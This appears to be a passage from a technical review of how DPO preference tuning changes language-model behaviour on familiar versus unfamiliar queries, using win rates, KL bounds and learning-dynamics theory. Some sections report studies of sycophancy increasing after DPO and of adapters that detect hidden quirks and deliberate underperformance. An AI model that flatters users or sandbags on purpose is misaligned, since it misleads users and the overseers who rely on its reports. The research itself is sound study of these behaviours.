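Another of their experiments avoids this problem because its starting point is clear. They fine-tuned Llama on news summaries, then on Reddit summaries, and then applied DPO with the Reddit preferences. DPO raised the win rate by 24.65 points on Reddit posts (from 67.23% to 91.88%) and by 9.16 points on news (from 56.40% to 65.56%).

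In summarisation, whenever DPO changed win rates by more than a few points, it changed them more in-domain than on news articles. This is consistent with the models changing less on news articles, but the summaries could also have changed just as much there and had less effect on the judge's choices.

OLMo showed the opposite pattern when answering questions. In all three runs, its win rate fell by 1 to 3.3 points on engineering questions and by 6.8 to 8.8 points on cookery questions. The other reading of the first run gives similar drops (1.28 and 7.66 points). If a smaller drop meant a smaller change, OLMo would have changed less on the engineering questions, which resembled its training data.

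Another run is evidence against the possibility that win rates simply fall more on cookery than on engineering, whatever the training data. Karouzos and colleagues trained OLMo on cookery questions, using responses from the larger Llama-3.3-70B as the chosen ones. Compared with the matching supervised checkpoint, the win rate fell by 1.47 points on cookery, now the in-domain subject, and by 8.64 on engineering. The drop was again larger on the unfamiliar questions, but this run also used synthetic pairs and a different starting checkpoint, so the subject was not the only change.

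The reinforcement-learning methods behaved differently from DPO on the summarisation task, even though they too used only Reddit preferences. Starting from the same Llama checkpoint, PPO lowered the win rate on Reddit posts from 59.57% to 44.30% and raised it on news from 36.07% to 59.69%. GRPO raised the win rate by 3 points on Reddit posts and by 22.7 points on news. Win rates on unfamiliar queries can therefore change a lot after training on one domain, so the news articles alone can't explain why DPO made smaller gains on them.

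The study also measured one aspect of the models' behaviour, but only on news articles. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 articles from each Llama model, then used embeddings to measure how much the summaries of the same article differed in meaning. This measure of variety was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning on Reddit posts and 0.24 after DPO on Reddit preferences, so DPO roughly halved the variety of the model's summaries on unfamiliar material. The study doesn't report the same measurement on Reddit posts, so we can't tell whether variety fell more there.

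A cooking example also suggests transfer, but it is weaker evidence. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the untuned Llama wrote about flavouring the gravy. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO on engineering questions, it explained how vegetables keep fat from smoking and the bird from burning. Karouzos and colleagues call this an engineering persona. But this example compares the model after both stages with the untuned model, so supervised fine-tuning on engineers' answers may have produced the persona before DPO started.

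### Refusals and sycophancy

Trait rates are easier to interpret than win rates, because a change in how often a trait appears is a change in behaviour whether or not a judge likes it. But they cover only one trait, so they are partial evidence.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, counted how often models gave harmful information in reply to a harmful request. They began with a LLaMA-7B model that had learned to follow general instructions but had no safety training. They then tuned it on a mixture of general preferences and preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of harmful requests with safer and less safe responses. Held-out requests from that dataset served as the in-domain test, and two other collections, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor, as the out-of-domain ones. LLaMA-3.1-70B was the judge. It agreed with human annotators on 98.4%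 of safety verdicts. The models' rates of harmful replies, with little randomness in sampling, were:

| Requests | Before DPO | After DPO | Fall in points | Share of harmful replies eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (in-domain) | 17.4% | 1.9% | 15.5 | 89% |
| BeaverTails (out-of-domain) | 57.9% | 12.6% | 45.3 | 78% |
| DataAdvisor (out-of-domain) | 91.4% | 2.6% | 88.8 | 97% |

DPO took the model from complying with nearly all DataAdvisor queries to complying with almost none, so at least 88.8% of its replies must have switched from complying to not complying. PPO, KTO and ORPO also reduced the rate of harmful replies by more percentage points on both unfamiliar sets than on the familiar one.

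These results are strong evidence that preference tuning can change behaviour a great deal on queries from outside the training set, but weaker evidence that it changed behaviour less in-domain. The in-domain rate of harmful replies could fall by at most 17.4 points, and DPO eliminated a similar share of the harmful replies on all three sets. The model may also have rewritten many in-domain replies that were already harmless, which would not affect this rate. Janiak and colleagues add that safety datasets cover so many subjects that it is hard to say what lies outside one, so BeaverTails and DataAdvisor may be more familiar to the model than the label "out-of-domain" implies.

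The same models' accuracy on ordinary instructions shows no such contrast. Accuracy here is how often the judge rated a response at least as factual as a reference answer. The gap between the in-domain set and AlpacaEval, an out-of-domain set of instructions, was 14.1 points before DPO and 14.6 after, so DPO moved the two scores by almost the same amount. The brevity score, however, was 12.5 points higher on in-domain instructions than on Reddit summarisation before DPO and 5.1 points lower after. The same DPO run can therefore change one trait almost equally across two domains while changing another very unequally.

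Sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, offers a different kind of test because developers rarely train it deliberately. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how often several open models endorsed users' stated opinions after each stage of training. Most of the increase in Tülu 3's rate came during supervised fine-tuning. DPO added another 7.2 percentage points, mainly on philosophy topics, where supervised fine-tuning had barely changed the rate. In another open model, SmolLM3, a preference-tuning method called APO left the rate unchanged. The Tülu 3 result shows that DPO can change one trait by different amounts on different topics. It doesn't show whether familiarity is the reason, because the topics aren't sorted by how closely they resemble the preference data.

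DPO had a larger effect on the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and then stayed level through reinforcement learning. The preference pairs looked neutral, so the increase appeared on queries they did not seem to address.

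To find the source of the sycophancy, the researchers trained new models on separate parts of the preference data. Training on pairs that GPT had judged reproduced less than half of the effect. Training only on pairs whose chosen responses came from a stronger model and rejected responses from a weaker one made the model more sycophantic than the original DPO version. Across two base models and training pipelines, the ratio between the sycophancy rates of the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses predicted how sycophantic the tuned model became.

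Here, a difference between two sets of responses transferred to the model's behaviour on other kinds of queries. A developer who looked only at queries similar to the preference pairs might have missed the change. But like the result on the variety of Llama's news summaries, this shows a change on out-of-domain queries without measuring the change on in-domain ones.

### Older and looser evidence

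Before these studies, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared supervised fine-tuning with PPO. As Janiak and colleagues summarise it, PPO generalised better to unfamiliar queries but gave less varied responses. These findings are about the quality and variety of responses, not how far a DPO model moved from its reference model on familiar versus unfamiliar queries.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) comes closer because it studies DPO's implicit reward, which is β times a response's log ratio and so seems ideal for measuring behavioural change. But researchers who test generalisation usually measure how often the implicit reward ranks the better of two responses higher, and this accuracy doesn't measure the size of the change.

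In an invented example, β is 0.1 and a familiar pair of responses has log ratios of 20 for the better response and 10 for the worse one. Their implicit rewards are 2 and 1, so the ranking is correct. On an unfamiliar pair, log ratios of 0.2 and 0.1 give rewards of 0.02 and 0.01. That ranking is also correct, so accuracy is 100% on both pairs, although tuning changed the unfamiliar responses' log-probabilities by only a hundredth as much. If the log ratios on the unfamiliar pair were 10 and 20 instead, accuracy there would be zero despite a large change. Limited generalisation of the implicit reward can therefore occur with either a small change on unfamiliar queries or a large one in the wrong direction.

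*Introspection Adapters* (2026), a more recent paper, describes small add-ons that train a language model to report behaviours it has learned, such as a hidden quirk or a habit of deliberately underperforming. The researchers trained two adapters for Llama 3.3 70B on the same data, which covered seven categories of behaviour, and added a DPO stage to only one. DPO made the reports substantially more accurate on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests. The researchers suspect that it taught the model not to report behaviours it didn't have.

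For that to happen, DPO must have changed the reports on unfamiliar tests as well as familiar ones. Accuracy alone can't show which reports changed more, because it rises when DPO corrects a false report but stays the same when DPO completely rewords a correct one. The comparison between adapters could easily be extended by having the same two models write reports for both sets of tests, then counting shifted tokens or estimating KL to measure how much DPO changed the reports in each set.

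## Why might DPO move a model less on queries unlike its training data?

DPO's loss has no terms for queries outside its training set, so training can change the model on them only through the weights that all queries share. If an unfamiliar query depends on those weights differently from the training queries, training should affect it less, which is the main theoretical reason to expect less change on out-of-domain queries. However, DPO may mostly add one fixed vector to the network's activations, whatever the query, in which case unfamiliar queries should change too.

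The DPO loss alone doesn't determine how much a model changes on queries unlike its training data. If a model stored a separate table of response probabilities for each query, DPO would change only the tables for the training queries. If a model instead had a single adjustable number, such as one controlling how likely it is to give long responses, changing that number would affect every query. Language models fall somewhere between these extremes.

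### How one training step affects another query

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a thesis that builds on a paper written with Danica Sutherland, starts from the smallest case. A network takes one training step on one example, u, and its log-probabilities on another example, o, change as a result. For a small step,

change on o ≈ −η · A(o) · K(o,u) · G(u)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The other three terms are:

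- G(u), the gap between the network's current predictions on u and the training target. It gives the push its strength and direction.
- K(o,u), a measure of similarity. A network computes a score for each possible token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. K is large when the weights that affect the logits on u also affect the logits on o.
- A(o), which converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. A token that already has nearly all the probability can hardly gain more, however much its logit rises.

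Ren illustrates this with a classifier of handwritten digits. One training step on a picture of a 4 made the network more likely to label a 9 as a 4, since the two look alike, but had almost no effect on how it labeled a 0.

In DPO, each pair pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected response's probability down, and each push has its own similarity to o. Both pushes shrink as the pair's margin grows, so updates become small once the training pairs are well separated, regardless of how much the model has changed on other queries.

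The similarity term is easiest to calculate if only the network's last layer is trainable and each response is a single token. K then depends on the dot product of two hidden states, the lists of numbers that the last layer receives for the two queries. Suppose these lists have equal length as vectors and a cosine of 0.2 (the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones). Suppose also that the reference model finds the same two responses equally likely on both queries. If training on the familiar query shifts the log of the ratio between the two responses' probabilities by 2.0, the shift on the unfamiliar query is a fifth of that, or 0.4:

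| Query | Shift in log ratio | Preferred response's new probability | KL(tuned‖reference), in nats | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Out-of-domain | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The log ratio moved five times as far in-domain as on the unfamiliar query, but KL is about seventeen times as large in-domain because it grows roughly with the square of a small shift. A tiny KL on unfamiliar queries can therefore make the effect of training on them look weaker than it was. If the cosine were negative, the same training would make the preferred response less likely on the unfamiliar query.

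A training run takes many steps, and their effects on an unfamiliar query can add up or cancel. Suppose each of 1,000 training pairs shifts the query's log ratio by 0.002. The total shift is 2.0 if all the shifts have the same sign, but typically only about 0.06 if each sign is random. A dataset whose chosen responses are consistently longer or more flattering could therefore have a large effect on queries about other subjects, while a dataset of unrelated factual corrections might have little.

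It is less certain how far this theory applies across queries. Ren tested it on language models with 410 million to about 3 billion parameters, and in most of the experiments the observed response belonged to the same prompt as the training response. In one exception, models became steadily more likely during supervised fine-tuning to answer one training question with the answer to another, so training on one prompt did affect responses to others. But the models had been trained to give those answers, and this kind of transfer is easier than transfer to a new response to a new kind of query.

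The theory also assumes that similarities between examples keep roughly the same order during training. Ren shows that for the digits, this order was fairly stable after an unstable start.

### The squeezing effect

Pushing down a rejected response has a side effect that Ren calls the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives four possible tokens probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and a training step pushes down the last one. The step lowers that token's logit and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. With a step of size 1, the new probabilities are about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The most likely token gains about ten points. Less than one point of that comes from the rejected token, and the rest comes from the two middle tokens, which were not rejected.

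If the same step pushes down the 70% token instead, the probabilities become about 60%, 28%, 11% and 1%, so the distribution spreads out. Squeezing is therefore worst when the rejected response was already unlikely. This is common in DPO because the rejected responses may come from another model and become less likely during training. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, traces squeezing to these "easy negatives". The loss on these pairs is small, but DPO often still pushes the rejected response down too hard. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) links squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and proposes a training method that penalises this curvature.

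DPO also pushes up a chosen response, which has the opposite side effect. The two side effects cancel only when both pushes apply after exactly the same text, and the chosen and rejected responses soon diverge. Ren simulated this with a vocabulary of 16 tokens. Training on chosen sequences alone flattened the model's predictions, while training on chosen and rejected sequences together concentrated them on fewer tokens.

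Language models showed a similar pattern. When Ren applied DPO after ten passes of supervised fine-tuning, the probabilities of most of the tracked responses fell, including those of the chosen responses and of ungrammatical strings unlike anything in the data. The probability of the model's most likely token at each position rose, both after the chosen response and after random text.

Squeezing can spread to other queries. The extent depends on how severe the squeezing is on the training example, how similar the other query is to the training query, and how confident the model already is on the other query. Any one rejected response may have a weak effect, but Ren argues that the effects of thousands add up because they all favour the outputs the model was already most likely to produce.

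The model would then give its most common response to an unfamiliar query even more often. That would fit Karouzos and colleagues' finding that DPO on Reddit preferences roughly halved the variety of Llama's news summaries. Yuan, Chen and colleagues' count of shifted tokens would miss much of this change, since a top token that becomes more probable still ranks first.

Probability can also move to responses that were unlikely before training. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) trained a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses became more likely at first and then less likely, and probability moved to two responses that never appeared in the preference data. Those two started with only about 4% of the probability between them, so squeezing alone would have made them less likely.

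### Chosen and rejected responses change roles

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025, revised by October 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues questioned whether the effect of a single step lasts through a whole DPO run. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions with rated responses, then collected the final model's responses to held-out UltraFeedback prompts and to out-of-domain prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset.

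Next, at each checkpoint saved during training, they split the DPO loss into a part that raises the probability of chosen responses and a part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. They then calculated whether a small training step on each part would make the final model's responses more or less likely.

On in-domain prompts, the chosen responses accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final responses, and the rejected ones had no clear effect on this movement. On out-of-domain prompts, the chosen responses moved the model towards its final responses early in training, while the rejected ones moved it away. Later in training, these effects reversed. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar reversal on out-of-domain prompts.

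The change on unfamiliar queries therefore differs from the in-domain change in more than size. Longer training can alter the source of this change as well as its size, and a study that measures only one checkpoint could miss that.

The calculation gives the direction of a step but not the total distance the model moved, so these results don't show on which set of queries the model changed more. If the final model gives the same response to an out-of-domain prompt as the reference model did, only more confidently, the calculation still counts steps towards that response as movement towards the final model. Late in training, learning from the rejected responses could therefore be teaching the model something new about unfamiliar prompts, as Wang and colleagues suggest, or mainly making it more confident in what it already preferred.

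The rejected part moved the model away from its final responses early in training, and the chosen part did so late. Removing either part at the stage when it did this lowered the win rate, so each seems to help by restraining the other when the two pull in opposite directions.

### When the network can't represent the reward

Learning dynamics describes how a model changes during training, but a separate problem concerns where training ends up. DPO's derivation assumes that the model can freely set the probability of each response to each query. Real networks can't, because they have far fewer weights than there are combinations of queries and responses.

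*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyzes DPO by treating each setting of the model's weights as a set of implicit rewards. When no setting matches the true rewards, DPO finds the one that best reproduces the judges' verdicts, counting each comparison as many times as it appears in the data. Queries outside the data aren't counted, so DPO can assign inaccurate rewards there without increasing its loss.

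Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. At θ = 0 they are equally likely, and the average reward is 2. The model can't make the first response more likely without making the second less likely.

Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first is better, so DPO raises θ. With β = 2, θ settles at about 0.5, and the probabilities become 51%, 19% and 31%. The second response, which is the best, is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen to 1.88. If nearly all the comparisons were between the first and second responses instead, θ would settle at about −0.25, the best response would rise to 42%, and the average reward would rise to 2.09. The judges' preferences are the same in both cases, and more comparisons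 of the same kind would not help.

The same thing can happen across queries. Changing a weight to fit thousands of comparisons about engineering may also change the model's answers about cooking, for better or worse. This theory therefore gives a reason to doubt that changes on unfamiliar queries will be improvements, but no general reason to expect them to be small.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a DPO variant that adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data during training. These numbers account for the part of the reward that the network can't represent, and a penalty limits them to adjustments that leave the ideal model unchanged. The mathematics is most accurate when β is large and the model stays close to its reference.

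They tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects. In the in-domain runs, they trained it on pairs of right and wrong answers from MMLU-Pro itself. In the out-of-domain runs, they trained it on UltraFeedback. Accuracy was 25.37% before tuning:

| Training data | After DPO | After AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (in-domain) | 46.60% | 51.95% |
| UltraFeedback (out-of-domain) | 27.06% | 39.26% |

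This design has an advantage over most comparisons in the literature because both rows use the same test and only the training data differ. DPO on UltraFeedback changed the model's answers more than its 1.7-point gain in average accuracy suggests. Accuracy rose by 7.5 points in engineering and 6.9 in business but fell by 5.5 in history and 3.6 in law, so much of the change cancelled out in the average.

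AuxDPO raised accuracy by 13.9 points with the same UltraFeedback data, so DPO's small gain wasn't the most the data could provide. But accuracy doesn't measure how far either model moved from its reference. AuxDPO may have changed more answers, or it may have changed them in a better direction.

### One direction for every query

The opposing account starts from the last step of the network's calculation. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, set it out as background to their own method and credit it to a 2025 paper by Raina and colleagues. For a choice between two possible next tokens, y⁺ and y⁻,

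log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) = h(x) · v

Here h(x) is the final hidden state for query x, and v is the difference between the output vectors of the two tokens. The most direct way to favour y⁺ is to move the hidden state along v, which is the same for every query.

If DPO does this by adding one fixed vector to the hidden state, the log ratio between the two tokens shifts by the same amount on every query. In the earlier example, the shift would be 2.0 on both the familiar and the unfamiliar query, so in each case the preferred response would rise to 88% and KL would be 0.33 nats.

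However, equal shifts don't always change behaviour equally. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of only 0.25% on an unfamiliar query. A shift of 2.0 raises this to 1.8%, and KL is about 0.02 nats. A shift of 0.4 gives the same KL on a query where that probability starts at 50%. A small KL on unfamiliar queries is therefore compatible with both accounts, and researchers would have to measure the shift in the log ratio itself to distinguish them.

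Jafari and colleagues acknowledge the argument's limits. The equation compares single tokens. For full responses, it holds exactly only where the two responses first diverge, because after that point the model is continuing different text. Different preference pairs also involve different tokens, so their vectors v differ. The claim that DPO adds roughly the same vector across examples depends on a further approximation, that the network responds linearly to training near its starting point.

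Experiments by Jafari and colleagues suggest that a single direction describes some traits better than others. MetaSteer uses DPO to train small additions to a model's attention layers so that the model can adopt a requested trait. For 150 traits and six models, they compared the average shift in the hidden states with a fixed direction calculated by a standard method. The two matched best for broad changes, such as a switch of language or output format, and less well for traits that depend on context, such as how a text develops its argument.

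If ordinary DPO works similarly, a preference for bullet points should transfer more evenly to unfamiliar queries than a preference for well-constructed arguments. But MetaSteer is designed to produce effects that vary with context, so it may rely less on a common direction than ordinary DPO does. Poor agreement with one fixed direction also doesn't rule out a better fit with another.

### A shared offset in the hidden states

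*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of a common direction. The researchers ran the same text through a model before and after preference tuning and recorded the change in the final hidden state at each token. They averaged these changes to get what they call the common-mode offset.

The offset was consistent across responses. In each of the six runs measured, separate offsets were computed for 900 rejected responses, and their median cosine with the overall average was above 0.97. The offsets for chosen and rejected responses also pointed in similar directions, with cosines of 0.83 to 0.996.

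DPO and related losses depend on the difference between two responses, so a shift that affects both equally doesn't change the loss. Li and colleagues tested this by adding the offset to the hidden states of untuned models. In four runs, it lowered the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected responses by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the margin between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. The loss therefore does little to restrain such a shift, which can grow large.

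In many of their runs, this eventually ruined the model's writing. One version of Llama-2 ranked the best of four responses first in 99.5% of held-out cases, but it repeated a single meaningless token when asked to write. Adding the learned offset to an untuned model reproduced the failure, but adding random vectors of the same size did not.

Instead of DPO, most of these runs used a loss that ranks responses by their average log-probability per token, without a reference model. Fourteen of the 17 base models tested with this loss collapsed. Standard DPO also produced a common offset, but that offset pointed only weakly towards any particular token, and the models kept writing normally.

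Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how large the margin per token must be before each loss stops increasing it. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response, so the required margin per token is small. With β = 0.1, for instance, a margin of 20 nats lowers the loss to 0.13, and in a 200-token response that is only 0.1 nats per token.

The evidence has two gaps when applied to unfamiliar queries. A high cosine shows that the offsets point the same way, but their sizes could still differ from query to query. Li and colleagues also compared prompts within their preference datasets, not prompts from different domains. Supervised fine-tuning without any ranking loss also produced a shared offset, so a shared offset doesn't show that the model has learned a preference.

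### What to expect on unfamiliar queries

The explanations lead to different expectations about both the size and the kind of change:

| Main source of change | Size of change on out-of-domain queries | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to training queries | Smaller as similarity falls, unless many small pushes add up | A weaker form of the in-domain change, or its reverse |
| Squeezing | Larger as training continues, even if each pair has little effect | More frequent use of responses the model already favoured |
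| Rewards the network can't represent | Could be small or large | Could favour better or worse responses |
| One common direction | Similar shift in log ratios on every query | The same broad trait, such as a format or tone |

More than one of these can operate in the same run. Similarity and a common direction, for example, may be two parts of one process. As Li and colleagues note, the hidden states of pretrained models already share a common average, so even unrelated queries have somewhat similar hidden states. If no two queries had a cosine below 0.5 in the last-layer example, a shift of 2.0 on a training query would produce a shift of at least 1.0 on every other query. Out-of-domain queries would change less than in-domain ones, but always more than their subject matter might suggest.

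Yuan, Chen and colleagues found a third as many shifted tokens on the FAVA prompts as on biographies, which is some evidence that a common direction is not the whole explanation. Their model was probably less certain on the FAVA prompts, so an equal shift in logits should have reordered at least as many tokens there. The shift in logits was therefore probably weaker on these unfamiliar prompts.

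## Does a smaller performance drop show a smaller behavioural change?

A smaller performance drop does not show a smaller behavioural change. A drop in a score proves that behaviour changed by at least a certain amount, but it sets no upper limit on the change. The size of the drop also depends on how much the score could vary before tuning and on whether tuning favoured good or bad responses. Unless both were the same for familiar and unfamiliar queries, behaviour on the unfamiliar ones could have changed less, equally or more, even though the score dropped less.

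### The least change that a drop can prove

Suppose a score gives every response a number from 0 to 1, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If tuning moved 10% of the probability from some responses to others, the worst case is that all of it went from right answers to wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 10 points. The average score therefore can't change by more than the total variation. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, total variation is at most √(KL/2), so

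|score after − score before| ≤ total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, use this argument to bound how much performance a model can lose on other tasks during fine-tuning. Their bound, √(2·KL), is twice as large as necessary because their proof allows the score to change by up to twice the total variation. The argument also applies to gains. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses the square root of KL to bound how far a model's average reward can rise above the reference model's.

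A KL of 0.02 nats allows a test score to change by at most 10 points, and a KL of 0.5 nats allows at most 50. At 2 nats the limit reaches 100 points, the largest change possible, which is why *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) caps the limit at 1 (100 points). The KL for a whole response often exceeds 2 nats. The GPT-2 model that Amini and colleagues used to test their estimator had a KL of 6.76 nats per response, so under this limit its score on any test could have changed by any amount.

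The inequality implies that a drop of d requires a KL of at least 2d². A 30-point drop (d = 0.3) therefore requires at least 0.18 nats. A 1-point drop requires only 0.0002 nats, but it can also occur with a KL of 20 nats. So although a large drop is good evidence that the model changed, a small drop is not evidence that it stayed the same.

The inequality applies only if the KL and the score are measured on the same queries. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) meets this condition by measuring KL on the tasks it uses to test for lost skills. Other studies measure KL on the training task and scores on other tasks. The inequality doesn't guarantee a link between those measurements, so any link these studies find is a fact about how networks learn.

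### What sets the size of a drop

For a single query, an exact formula shows what the inequality leaves out. Let w(y) = π(y|x)/πref(y|x), the number of times more probable tuning made response y, and let f(y) be the response's score. Averaged over the reference model's responses, w is exactly 1, because the tuned model's probabilities add up to one. The tuned model's average score is the sum of π·f, which equals the sum of πref·w·f, or the average of w·f over the reference model's responses. Writing E for that kind of average,

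score change = E[w·f] − E[f] = E[w·f] − E[w]·E[f] = Cov(w, f) = ρ · σf · σw

The middle step uses the fact that E[w] is 1, and the last one is the definition of a correlation. The formula involves no approximation. It requires only that the reference model give some probability, however tiny, to everything the tuned model might write. The three factors are:

- σw, the size of the change. This is the standard deviation of w. It is zero if tuning changed no response's probability, and for small changes KL is about σw²/2.
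- σf, the room for the score to vary. This is the standard deviation of the scores of the reference model's responses. If a share p of the answers are right, it is √(p(1−p)), which is 0.5 when p is 50% and only 0.22 when p is 95%.
- ρ, the correlation between w and f. It is positive if tuning favoured good responses, negative if it favoured bad ones, and zero if the changes in probability had nothing to do with the score.

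Here are some invented cases:

| Query | σw | σf | ρ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain, half the answers right | 0.4 | 0.50 | −0.5 | 50% → 40% |
| Out-of-domain, nearly all right | 0.4 | 0.22 | −0.5 | 95% → 90.6% |
| Out-of-domain, half right | 1.0 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 50% → 45% |

The model's behaviour changed by the same amount, σw, on the first two queries, and tuning favoured wrong answers to the same degree on both. But accuracy fell by 10 points on the first and by 4.4 on the second, because the reference model's answers to the second query were nearly all correct and their scores hardly varied. On the third query, behaviour changed two and a half times as much as on the first, but accuracy fell only half as much.

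For right-or-wrong scores, ρ² is the share of the variance in w that separates right answers from wrong ones. When ρ = −0.5, this share is a quarter. The other three quarters come from tuning that shifts probability among the right answers or among the wrong answers, which doesn't affect accuracy.

Pinsker's inequality allows for the largest possible sizes of both of the other factors. For a small change, √(KL/2) is about σw/2, which is the size the formula gives when σf is 0.5 and ρ is 1 or −1. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) combines the inequality with a term for how much the reward varies. Its proof relates the ideal model's gain on a prompt to the variance of the reward among the starting model's responses to that prompt, so there is little to gain when those responses all earn about the same reward.

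Researchers can't tell from a test's overall accuracy how much room the score had to change on each question. A model that scores 50% may get every question right half the time, or it may nearly always get half the questions right and the other half wrong. In the first case, σf is 0.5 on every question. In the second, it is close to zero on every question, so the same σw would barely change the score. To find out which case applies, researchers have to sample several responses per question from the reference model before tuning.

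Estimating σw and ρ from the same samples rarely works for long responses. A KL of 6.76 nats on a query implies that σw is at least 29, and most of that comes from responses that the reference model almost never writes, so a sample of ordinary size would miss them. If the reference model is right half the time, accuracy can change by at most 50 points, so with σw this large, ρ must be within about 0.03 of zero. Almost none of the change in such a model's responses affects the score, so comparing KL directly is better.

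### A large change that leaves the score alone

A change of style is the simplest example of a large σw with a ρ of zero. Suppose the reference model answers a query in plain paragraphs 90% of the time and in bullet points 10% of the time, and tuning reverses these figures. If 70% of the answers are right in either format, accuracy is 70% before and after, although tuning has moved 80% of the probability from paragraphs to bullet points. The KL is 1.76 nats, and from that figure alone, Pinsker's inequality shows only that accuracy changed by at most 94 points.

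Much of preference tuning concerns style. If the in-domain test rewards the new style and the out-of-domain test has a fixed answer key, the same change in style would affect the first score but not the second.

*CapTrack* (2026) followed models through several stages of training for legal and medical use and found the largest losses in robustness and default behaviours, so a test of factual knowledge alone would have understated the change. In its DPO runs, the models lost little on average, which could mean that they barely changed or that they changed in ways its tests don't measure.

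Khan and colleagues found that accuracy and behaviour did not change together on the same test. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to solve mathematics problems in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, the reinforcement-learning method GRPO, and their own method, which trains the model partly on responses from its earlier checkpoints. As well as accuracy, they measured how varied the model's final answers were over repeated attempts, using entropy.

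| Model | Accuracy | Entropy of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.1% | 2.45 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.4% | 0.85 |
| GRPO | 63.5% | 1.35 |
| Khan and colleagues' method | 62.8% | 1.28 |

All three methods raised accuracy by 14 or 15 points, but supervised fine-tuning reduced the variety of answers much more than the others did. The starting model and the test were the same each time, so starting scores can't explain this difference.

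### Starting scores

In the invented 95% query, a high starting score led to a small drop. A low starting score can also lead to a small drop, because no score can fall below zero. In Yuan, Chen and colleagues' experiment, LLaMA-3's accuracy on false-premise questions fell by 26.9 points after DPO. LLaMA-2 started at 22.99% on those questions, so its accuracy could have fallen by at most 22.99 points.

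Dividing each drop by the starting score is a common remedy, and it works well when a disturbance turns about the same share of each model's successes into failures. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a drop in *PersonaCUABench* that occurred even though the models didn't change. They gave nine models 74 web browser tasks. A simulated user then rephrased each task in the words of someone such as a retired person or a manager with a deadline, sometimes leaving out requirements or adding new ones. Average task completion was 68.9% with the original instructions and 44.1% with the rephrased ones.

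Models with higher starting scores tended to lose more points. Kimi K3 started highest, at 76.8%, and lost 28 points, while Muse Glimmer 30B started lowest, at 54.8%, and lost 19. As a share of the starting score, these losses were almost the same, at 37% and 35%. Across the nine models, the starting score had a correlation of −0.60 with the change in points, but only −0.14 with the relative change.

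Nine models are too few to be sure of this. If there were no relationship, a correlation as strong as −0.60 would still turn up about one time in eleven. Starting scores also leave a lot unexplained, since Grok 4.6 and MiniMax M3 both started at about 68.5% but lost 19 and 31 points. Still, the benchmark results are a reason not to assume that the larger of two drops reflects the larger disturbance, since Kimi K3 and Muse Glimmer received the same kinds of rephrased request and lost similar shares of their successes.

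Relative drops aren't a general solution either. In the invented 50% and 95% cases, σw was the same on both queries, yet the relative drops were 20% and 4.6%. The right correction depends on how the change works, which researchers are usually trying to find out.

The OLMo safety run, where the smaller drop was on cybercrime prompts, shows how much depends on this choice. The minimum values in this table follow from the scores alone:

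| | Violence (in-domain) | Cybercrime (out-of-domain) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses | 95.64% → 63.14% | 99.78% → 74.52% |
| Drop in points | 32.5 | 25.3 |
| Relative drop | 34% | 25% |
| Unsafe responses | 4.36% → 36.86% | 0.22% → 25.48% |
| Growth in unsafe responses | 8.5 times | 116 times |
| Minimum total variation | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Minimum KL(tuned‖reference) | 0.52 nats | 0.99 nats |

This lower bound on the KL is tighter than the one from Pinsker's inequality. Sorting responses into safe and unsafe discards detail, which cannot raise the KL, so the KL between the two pairs of percentages is a lower bound on the KL between the full distributions. For violence prompts it is 0.6314·log(0.6314/0.9564) + 0.3686·log(0.3686/0.0436), or 0.52 nats. The figure for cybercrime is higher because unsafe responses were so rare there before tuning, and KL(tuned‖reference) is most sensitive to rare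 responses that become common.

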